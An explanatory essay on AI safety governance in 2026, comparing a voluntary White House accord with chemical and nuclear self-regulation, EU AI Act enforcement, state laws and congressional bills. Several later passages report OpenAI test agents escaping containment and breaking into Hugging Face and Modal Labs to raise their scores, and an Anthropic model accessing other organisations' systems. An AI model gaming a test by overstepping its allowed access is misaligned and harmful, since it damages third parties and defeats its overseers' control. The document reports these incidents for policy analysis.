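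The deadlines are still useful. In September, nobody could have accused a signatory without an auditor of breaking its promise, because the company could say it was still working on finding one. From 1 January, a journalist can ask each of the six companies for its auditor's name, and a refusal will be news, which puts mild but real pressure on them. The deadlines did not make the accord binding. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report by the news site Semafor that still calls it "nonbinding".

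### Which kind of regulation this is

The Force is government coordination, while the accord is self-regulation. Trump's signature doesn't change that, because he took on no power to approve the companies' standards or punish a company that ignores them. The external auditors don't change it either, because the companies hire them.

The accord is also a weak example of self-regulation. In the town with the warm fridges, the restaurants' association agreed on 5°C and could take away a member's sticker. Under an arrangement like the accord, each restaurant would choose its own temperature, hire someone to check that its fridge stays there, and read the result in private. The owners would have agreed to meet and discuss temperatures, and might eventually settle on a common one. The health office would have asked them all to hire their testers by the end of the year.

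The promises could have legal consequences without a new law, because American consumer law forbids companies to deceive their customers and the Federal Trade Commission can act against those that do. If a company advertised that an independent auditor had checked its models when none had, the accord's voluntary status would be no defence. But the law would punish the false advertisement, not the missing audit, so a company that said little about its audits would face little risk under it.

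The December meeting gives a little support to Su's October claim that the Force would help the leading companies coordinate, because the Force got six rivals to accept the same dates without a law. The harder test will come when a company misses a date. Daws reported that Clayton might let the industry set up its own standards organisation. That arrangement would become co-regulation only if a public authority could overrule the organisation. The Force doesn't have that power today, and Congress would probably have to grant it.

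## Whether industries police themselves well

Pedro Sánchez, the Spanish prime minister, told employers and union officials in a speech that self-regulation does not work, eight days before Trump praised the AI companies for "self-policing". *Spain's prime minister thinks the AI industry's safety warnings are partly a fundraising strategy* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he had read an interview in which one of the "techno-oligarchs" asked for trust, and that his answer was no. Sánchez compared today's executives with William Vanderbilt, a nineteenth-century American railway owner who told a reporter that he cared about his stockholders and not the public. He said some business leaders still claim that regulation hurts innovation, as they did 150 years ago.

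Sánchez was talking mainly about motives, but motives alone don't determine whether an industry polices itself well. American chemical companies and nuclear operators both wanted to make money and both wrote their own safety rules, with very different results.

### The case for self-regulation

The people who build a frontier model usually find its weaknesses first. Before release they may be the only people who can run it, so a government inspector would have to ask them what to test. But their company has a conflict of interest. If, a month before a planned release, a team finds that the model gives useful help with chemical weapons, the managers who judge how serious the finding is will lose money by calling it serious. The engineers' expertise is a good reason to let them help design the tests, though it doesn't justify letting the company judge its own results.

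Companies can also change their rules quickly. A legislature may need years to pass a law about chatbots, and by then developers may be selling agents that work for days on their own. An industry association could rewrite its code of conduct within weeks. But a company can loosen a rule just as quickly, and it is most tempted to do so when the rule starts to cost money. If nobody can punish the company for dropping the rule, it will last only as long as the company wants to keep it.

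The last part of the case is that the public tends to blame a whole industry after a bad accident, so every company has a reason to want its rivals to be careful. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that this shared blame is also the weakness of self-regulation, because the harm from a failure often falls on the industry as a whole instead of the company that caused it.

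Economists call this problem free riding. In a hypothetical industry, ten companies can each spend $10 million on safety, and each company's spending protects public trust worth $50 million, shared equally among the ten. If they all spend the money, each gains $50 million for $10 million. But a company that quietly stops saves $10 million and loses only its $5 million share of the trust it would have protected. Every company has the same incentive, so all ten may stop. A $6 million fine would make stopping unprofitable, provided that someone could detect the cheating and collect the money.

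Lenox also warns that careless companies may join a scheme because membership makes them look respectable, and that existing members may relax once the public stops watching them.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public approval of the American chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and the industry's own polls showed that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members made most of the industry's output, launched a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to accept ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices.

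The codes set requirements for companies' practices but not for their results. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could in principle comply with a trivial change, such as using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently broke the codes, but through the late 1990s it never did.

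In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether this made members cleaner. They used a federal database in which factories must report their emissions of toxic chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

Because some chemicals are far more poisonous than others, the researchers weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by the inverse of the amount of each that American law treats as a reportable spill. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then predicted each factory's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry, and scored it by how far its actual emissions were above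 or below the prediction. A company counted as improving if the average score of its factories, weighted by their size, fell from one year to the next.

Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and afterwards they improved more slowly than non-members. The second result is less certain. King and Lenox found it when they compared members with non-members, allowing for size, public visibility and similar differences. It was no longer statistically significant when they looked only at changes within each company, although that test could detect little because few companies joined or left. The data do support the conclusion that joining didn't make companies improve faster.

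Weighted emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half. Improvement sped up after 1990, but mostly among companies outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn attention to the non-members, in which case it did some good without changing its own members much. They measured routine pollution because serious accidents are too rare to compare, so the programme may have prevented some accidents without the effect appearing in their data.

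The industry replied that it had since replaced the codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later became more positive, citing in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* a federal report that credits the research with helping Responsible Care "achieve its promise".

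### How nuclear operators inspect one another

Ten years before Responsible Care, American nuclear operators founded a much stricter organization, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

INPO sends each plant a team made up of its own staff and people from other operators, who know from their own work what a well-run plant looks like. According to slides from CSIS, a Washington think tank, the industry helps develop the standards but INPO makes the final decision, so every plant faces the same ones. The team examines the plant's performance as well as its manuals, and the plant receives a numerical grade. Inspectors brief the company's chief executive. If the company doesn't fix a problem, INPO can take it to the board, and pressure from INPO can lead to new managers or even a shutdown.

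INPO's reports are confidential, like the audits under the White House accord, but unlike those audits, its grades reach people who can act on them. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists pressure from other operators and insurance rates among the reasons it works. A chief executive with a poor grade has to face colleagues from the rest of the industry, whose own plants are assessed the same way.

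Even so, some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and the industry responded by giving it more authority. *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that INPO still had no legal power over operators and that the industry had not set it up to replace the government's regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC licenses and inspects plants and can fine their owners.

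King and Lenox report that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has twice shown the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) its assessment of a member, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in detail, called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". An operator that ignored INPO's advice had to consider that the NRC could close its plant.

Insurance has a similar effect. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, all operators share the bill when an accident at one plant costs more than its insurance covers. Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the NRC, calls this a "suicide pact" and argues that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance. INPO's grades also affect premiums, so a careless operator pays for some of its carelessness itself, as it does with the $6 million fine in the example of the ten companies.

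The United States hasn't had another accident like Three Mile Island, which is good evidence that the whole system works. It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to INPO, because the NRC also tightened its requirements after 1979 and serious accidents were rare before then too. A nuclear consultant told E&E News, in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that INPO's oversight "goes well beyond what the NRC does", so it at least doesn't just duplicate the government's inspections.

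New companies may be INPO's next problem. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it, but several nuclear start-ups are balking at joining, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman*. Start-ups with no working reactor don't have the decades of shared habits or the shared insurance bill that older operators have, so they may see membership only as a cost.

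### The best reply to Sánchez

INPO is the best evidence against Sánchez's claim. It has policed a dangerous industry for more than four decades, and its inspectors look for problems that a government inspector might miss. Nuclear executives were no more virtuous than Vanderbilt, but they had set up a system in which one company's carelessness cost the others money, and then cost the careless company money too.

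This reply only partly answers Sánchez, because INPO never worked alone. King's list of what makes such schemes effective begins with pressure from outside groups or the threat of government regulation, followed by impartial checks on whether members comply. When a White House commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling after the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said it would be "in addition to strong federal regulation", Claims Journal (2010) reported. Sánchez was right about self-regulation that nobody can enforce. If he meant that industry rules are useless even with a regulator behind them, the nuclear industry is a strong counterexample.

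His suspicion about fundraising is harder to judge. Nine days before the speech, Amodei had published an essay urging the industry to slow down, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory, had supported it. Asking to slow down is an odd way to raise money. It does advertise how powerful the product is, but a warning can be true even if it is also good for business.

### What AI companies did with earlier promises

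AI companies had made safety promises to a president before the accord. Fifteen companies signed eight voluntary commitments at Joe Biden's White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers before release, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the question described. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 answers. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

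The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Meta scored 67%, Nvidia 50% and Apple, which signed much later, 13%. Neither AMD nor xAI signed.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but 17% fits its scores for individual companies.) Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%. Only Google and Inflection could show that they had empowered their trust and safety teams. The accord's signatories have now made a very similar promise about an internal team, though most of them hadn't shown that they were keeping the first one.

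These scores measure what a company can show in public, which isn't always what it does. A company with excellent security might say little about it, because a detailed description would help thieves. Some scores are also too high. The average for labelling AI-made images and sound was 92%, partly because companies that made neither got full marks. Wang and colleagues did not score the companies' conduct before they signed, so the results can't show that the promises changed anything, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have scored well without them.

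Still, a promise that outsiders can't check is weak evidence of safety. Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the design of the commitments. Many were vague, and nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept them.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | The 2023 White House commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Each company, within broad codes | INPO, for all plants | Each company, within broad promises |
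| Who checks | The company itself | INPO's teams | Nobody in particular |
| What can happen to a company that fails | Expulsion, which nobody had suffered | Higher premiums, or trouble with the NRC | Criticism |

The White House commitments look much more like Responsible Care than like INPO. AI has one advantage over chemicals because only a few companies train frontier models. In a small group, one or two members may care enough about the industry's reputation to do more than their share, and everyone can see who isn't trying. But nuclear utilities faced little competition from one another, while Su described competition in AI as fierce. AI companies also don't share an insurance bill, as the utilities did.

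Outsiders also know much less about AI companies than King and Lenox knew about chemical factories. Their study depended on a law that made every large factory report its emissions, whether or not it belonged to Responsible Care. Without those reports, the industry could have credited the programme for its falling pollution.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Su suggested that companies should learn from one another, which several of AMD's customers were already doing. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit industry association for AI safety, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

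The Forum publishes technical reports on managing the risks of frontier models. Some cover safety frameworks, in which a developer sets out how it will handle dangerous abilities in its models. These frameworks are the core of another set of voluntary promises that companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had agreed to privately share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from people trying to misuse them, and worrying new capabilities.

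This kind of sharing can be valuable even without penalties. If one developer discovers a trick that makes its model ignore its safeguards, the same trick may work on a rival's model, and warning the rival takes little effort. Companies also have less incentive to free ride, because others may stop sharing with a company that never shares anything. But a warning doesn't oblige the rival to fix the flaw or delay a release.

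The six members had the six highest scores in Wang and colleagues' study, averaging 74% against 41% for the other companies. The Forum's work can't explain the whole gap. Its members were large developers with safety teams and plenty to publish, and four of them had founded it because they were already interested in the subject. Membership itself also earned them some of the points for sharing information.

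Neither Nvidia nor AMD was a member at the end of 2024. Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which were members, design chips for their own data centres, but no member was mainly a chipmaker. AMD would have had few discoveries of its own about frontier models to report, but it could have told developers about other things they might want to know, such as security flaws in the chips their models run on.

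### When cooperation breaks competition law

Responsible Care was weak partly because competition law often limits how far an association can punish its members, as King and Lenox note. Competition law could also restrict what AI companies do together. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between rivals, such as price-fixing, whatever the justification, and judge many others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

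An agreement between competitors to delay a product is one of the riskier kinds under antitrust law. If three developers each plan to release a new model in March, any one of them can decide alone to wait until September and do more testing. If all three agree to wait, customers go without the new models for six months, and each company can keep selling its old model without worrying that the others will overtake it. A court could treat this as an agreement to restrict supply, even if all three sincerely wanted more time for testing.

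Safety is not an automatic defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an American engineers' society that barred its members from discussing fees until a customer had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this argument, saying that Congress had decided in favour of competition and a private association couldn't decide otherwise. The three developers could argue that their delay was short and aimed at a specific danger, but they would be taking a real legal risk.

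The three companies could lower the risk by agreeing on a test instead of a date. Each would then release its model when it passed, so a company with a safer model could go first. Warning a rival about a security flaw carries even less risk, as long as the companies don't discuss prices or launch plans. A law that ordered all three to wait would largely remove the problem, because they would be obeying the law instead of a private agreement.

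Encouragement from the Super Intelligence Force would help less. Officials can decline to bring a case, but their approval doesn't change the statute, and customers who have lost money can sue for three times their losses. The issue is a practical one for OpenAI and Anthropic because executives of both have proposed coordinated slowdowns, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator launches broad investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI over AI safety* (2026).

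### The Federal Trade Commission inquiry

From what is known, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation appears to concern consumer protection rather than collusion between the companies. Readers could easily assume otherwise because Xinhua mentioned those proposals in a report about the investigation.

News of the FTC investigation came out on 30 September, the day after the accord. According to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026), the FTC had opened the investigation earlier in the year, and it also covered METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. On the same day, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) described the subject of the investigation as possible harm to consumers.

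On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are orders to hand over evidence before any lawsuit. Each was more than 50 pages long, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. The agency wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. It planned to make leading executives testify about their products, and later to send demands to other AI organisations.

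The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is comparing what the companies told customers about safety with what they did. Curi relied on one unnamed person for the scope of the inquiry and reported nothing about competition law. The FTC also enforces that law, so it could widen the investigation. An open investigation doesn't mean that either company has broken the law.

The FTC's inquiry gives companies that promise to police themselves a little of the outside oversight that the NRC provides in nuclear power, because the FTC can demand documents and take a company to court. But its power is narrower than the NRC's, which can close a plant because it is unsafe. The FTC would have to show that an AI company had misled consumers or treated them unfairly.

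## What binding AI law could require in autumn 2026

The European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, is the regulator whose powers over AI come closest to the NRC's over nuclear plants. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. These models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do a wide range of tasks.

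Every provider of such a model must document how it built the model, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also test it for dangers, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will.

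Most large developers meet these duties by following a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with the companies' input and the Commission approved. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories, and Meta as the most prominent company that didn't sign. The Code resembles co-regulation, but the law behind it is binding, so a company that rejects the Code has to show that it complies with the law in some other way.

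### What the Commission can demand

The Commission's mildest power is to request documents and answers. Under the Commission's online text of *Article 91*, a request must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers. The Commission can therefore obtain information that the White House accord lets a company keep internal. Whether that makes models safer depends on what the Commission asks, and Christoph warns that the system could produce paperwork with no useful safety information.

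If the answers aren't enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model to check whether a provider is complying or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let officials ask for the source code, the model weights and any other access that the company's employees have. Officials can also make the company switch off logs that would record their tests, because it could otherwise read the test questions and train its model to pass.

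The Commission can hire outside experts for this, and it checks at least the previous 12 months for contracts between them and the company. Under the accord, however, each company picks and pays its own auditor. The main objections to European evaluations are practical. Christoph describes the AI Office's team for these models as small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. Giving more people access to a model's weights also creates more opportunities for theft, although the experts must follow security protocols. The technology trade association CCIA Europe (2026) told the Commission in April that its draft procedure needed "significant improvements".

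Under Article 93, the Commission can respond to a problem by telling a provider to comply with the law, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power matters most when a company's managers think a risk is worth taking and the Commission disagrees. A mistake in using it would also do the most harm. If the Commission withdrew a model over a danger that turned out not to exist, every European hospital and business that relied on the model would have to replace it.

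### Whether the Commission can test a model before release

No company needs the Commission's approval to launch a model, and Article 92 doesn't mention evaluation before release. But Stan's article about Su says the Commission can "demand evaluations before a model reaches the market", as does an earlier article it links to, The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The rest of Stan's summary matches the law. The Commission can restrict a model, the fine can reach 3% of turnover or €15 million, and a provider based outside the EU generally needs a representative inside it.

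It is less clear whether the Commission could insist on an early test. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, as 张颖 (2026) explains in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*. A company could argue that its unreleased model isn't yet a general-purpose AI model, so the AI Office has nothing to evaluate.

There are two good reasons to think the Commission has authority over a model before its release. First, as Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a provider of a systemic-risk model has to manage risks throughout the model's lifecycle, including development before release. It would be odd if the Commission could enforce that duty only after launch. Second, the procedural rules let the Commission keep a model off the market as an urgent interim measure if there is a risk of serious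 damage and the company appears at first sight to have broken the Act. That power would be of little use if the Commission had no authority over a model until people could buy it.

So the Commission can probably demand to test a model a company is about to release in Europe. Its case is much weaker for a model the company plans to keep in its laboratory. The Next Web presented the Commission's power as settled, but a court may have to decide the question.

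### What the Commission has done so far

Before August, the Commission had to rely on companies' goodwill. It sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June to share it, The Next Web reported.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. 张颖 reports that they went to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

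Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) then reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model had accessed the systems of three other organisations. Both developers had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Constantin.

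These cases may fall into the gap in the definition, because the break-ins happened during testing. Lawyers told reporters that the Act's research exemption excludes testing from its scope. Even Pistillo, who argues that the Act covers many models that companies use only internally, thinks it arguably excludes testing before any internal use. The Commission's best argument is probably that a developer that can't contain a model during tests has failed in its duty to manage risks throughout the model's life. That argument is stronger if the company later released the model, or meant to.

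In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. As of early December, it doesn't seem to have done any of these or fined anyone under the new powers. Four months is too short to call this weak enforcement. Christoph notes that the Commission's early cases under its law on online platforms produced no fines in the first year either. The Commission also says it prefers to start with talks, which it calls "a first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

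### How large a fine could be

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with €20 billion in turnover therefore risks a fine of up to €600 million. Below €500 million in turnover, the €15 million limit applies, and it is a larger share of turnover for smaller providers. For a provider with €300 million in turnover, it is 5%. The Commission must, however, keep the actual fine proportionate to the offence.

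The same ceiling applies to a company that refuses to answer questions or blocks an evaluation. Christoph gives a lower ceiling for this, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but Article 101 contains no such limit. With a lower ceiling, a company with something serious to hide might prefer to refuse, because refusing could cost it, for example, only €200 million, while breaking a safety duty could cost it €600 million.

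The Commission must give a provider at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings before deciding on a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

A large enough fine removes the incentive to free ride, but even €600 million might not deter a developer that expects to earn billions by releasing a model six months before its rivals. The Commission might also go easy on an American developer to avoid US tariffs. In July it fined Google $1 billion under a different law, and Trump responded by threatening large tariffs on the EU, according to The Next Web.

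### Whether the law reaches AMD

These duties fall on the company that puts a model on the European market under its own name, so a company that only sells chips has none of them.

AMD does more than sell chips, though. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Instella, a language model that AMD released in 2025, has about 3 billion parameters, or weights. AMD trained it on about 4 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common rule of thumb for training compute is to multiply the two figures together and then by six:

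6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²² FLOP

That is just under the threshold. The Commission's own examples, which have between 0.6 and 3.8 billion parameters, fall on both sides of it, according to figures PPC Land reports. A slightly larger AMD model would probably count, and a smaller one could too if it were versatile enough. AMD would then have to meet the basic duties on documentation, copyright and training data. The systemic-risk duties start at more than a hundred times Instella's compute.

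World Labs' models are harder to classify under the Commission's test. A world model that produces three-dimensional scenes doesn't clearly meet it, but one that turns a written prompt into video does. World Labs doesn't seem to have published how much compute it used for training.

AMD could also become a provider by modifying someone else's model, but only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, AMD would have to use more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Adapting a model to run well on AMD's chips would take far less compute.

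If AMD became a provider, its small models could expose it to a large fine, because the ceiling depends on the provider's total turnover, not its revenue from models. At 3% of AMD's 2025 revenue of $34.6 billion, the ceiling would be about $1.04 billion. The Commission would be very unlikely to impose anything close to that for missing paperwork on a small model.

### State laws and California's suit against OpenAI

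The United States has no equivalent federal law, but some states have passed their own. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and places its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, but it was not due to take effect until 2027.

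SB 53 covers unreleased models more clearly than the EU's AI Act does. Pistillo quotes its requirement that large developers assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their models. 张颖 adds that SB 53 counts the compute used to retrain a model, and that an Illinois law explicitly covers development itself. But under both laws, the main disclosure duties begin when a company deploys a model.

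Disclosure laws are cheap to run and leave companies free to choose their own safety methods. They also let outsiders compare companies, as King and Lenox did with the federal emissions database. But publishing a weak safety plan doesn't make it stronger, and SB 53 doesn't let California take a dangerous model off the market. Its penalties are also small. The maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.005% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion.

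California also sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The allegation has not yet been proven. 张颖 reports that OpenAI's team noticed unusual communications during tests in May and let the training continue. If that is right, it will help the state show that the attack was foreseeable.

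A state can sue even if the victim chooses not to. 张颖 points out that Hugging Face did not publicly try to hold OpenAI responsible and instead worked with it to repair the damage. That may have been sensible for Hugging Face, but it did nothing to protect the next company that an escaped agent might attack. Although a lawsuit comes after the harm, it may still make other developers more careful, particularly if the damages are large.

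### The bills in Congress and Anthropic's draft

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals on frontier AI from members of Congress. None was law in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

Anthropic had been circulating its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

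| Proposal | Main mechanism | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | A regulator that can block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Stronger ones survive |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Stronger ones survive |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to third parties, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Stronger ones survive |
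| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who need no licence; the government must persuade a court before it can block a model | Overrides some of them |

The MONITOR Act includes the power to approve models before release, which The Next Web wrongly described as a routine power of the Commission. Approval before release is attractive because nobody can recall a model's weights once strangers have downloaded them. It also puts the burden of proof on the company, which knows the model best. But a regulator may be too cautious, because it gets more blame for approving a dangerous model than for delaying a useful one. It would also be slow if it had too few experts. Approval before release would not alone have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI was still testing the agents.

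The SAFE AI Act deals with that problem more directly, because evaluators inside a company could see a model misbehave during training. But inspectors who share an office with engineers for years may start to think like them and become less independent. The NRC limits how long its inspectors stay at a nuclear plant for this reason. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, which is a long time in AI. The bill's limits on the growth of capabilities would probably be the most serious of all these proposals for AMD, because its customers buy chips partly to train more capable models.

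The FRONTIER Act's lack of binding standards can be defended, because a technical standard written in 2026 could be obsolete by 2028. But without them, developers would know less in advance about what might get a model blocked.

Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A court would protect developers from officials who wanted to punish them for their politics, which is a real danger when a president's own appointees supervise AI. But "imminent" is a demanding test. If evaluators found that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon but knew of nobody who was trying, a judge could reasonably decide that the danger was serious but not imminent. The Commission, by contrast, can order interim measures without going to court first if it finds a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach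 of the law.

The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Developers reasonably object to following different rules in every state, and a single strong federal law would be simpler for everyone. But if the federal law were weaker than the state laws it replaced, the public would lose protection it already had. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

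Support for regulation within the industry extends beyond companies that write their own bills. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argued in September that regulation should not automatically be considered bad, as Gao (2026) reports in *Microsoft AI chief says regulation is not a bad thing*. He also said that companies should not create things they cannot control. Microsoft is one of AMD's lead customers for Helios.

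## Whether AI can be developed fast and safely at once

Reporters in Taipei asked Su about slowing down because the heads of four leading AI developers, Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis, had called for it in September. The four are rivals who seldom agree. Su replied that the industry could move fast and be safe at the same time, which put her at odds with people who had firsthand experience of frontier models misbehaving.

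### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing its agents' cybersecurity skills when some of them attacked real companies, including Hugging Face and the cloud company Modal Labs. They were trying to raise their test scores, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). METR investigated and found that about 700 agents had taken part. The damage was small, but Altman called the incident the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", and OpenAI paused some of its training.

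That month, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. They wanted the industry to be able to slow down if necessary, but did not call for an immediate slowdown.

In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" because models would soon be able to improve themselves without human help. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had agreed on "shared safety bars", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, then resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls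 for AI pacing* (2026).

### What the laboratory heads proposed

Amodei published the most detailed plan on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

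His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

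Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Amodei asked governments to make other developers match it. These evaluators would see far more than the White House accord requires auditors to see. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The second step depends on rivals joining in and on government help, since competition law limits joint slowdowns. The third step is the hardest. Amodei thought countries might first ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and agreeing on a "speed limit" for self-improving AI harder still.

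Altman had told OpenAI's staff the day before that the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). He endorsed Amodei's call within hours and promised evaluators the same access. A day later he welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before starting. OpenAI would write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the work is safe, before any training run it expected to "significantly increase capability", as Constantin reports in *Sam Altman* (2026). His reasons overlapped with Amodei's. He feared that people would lose control of AI and that a few people or companies would control too much of it, according to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

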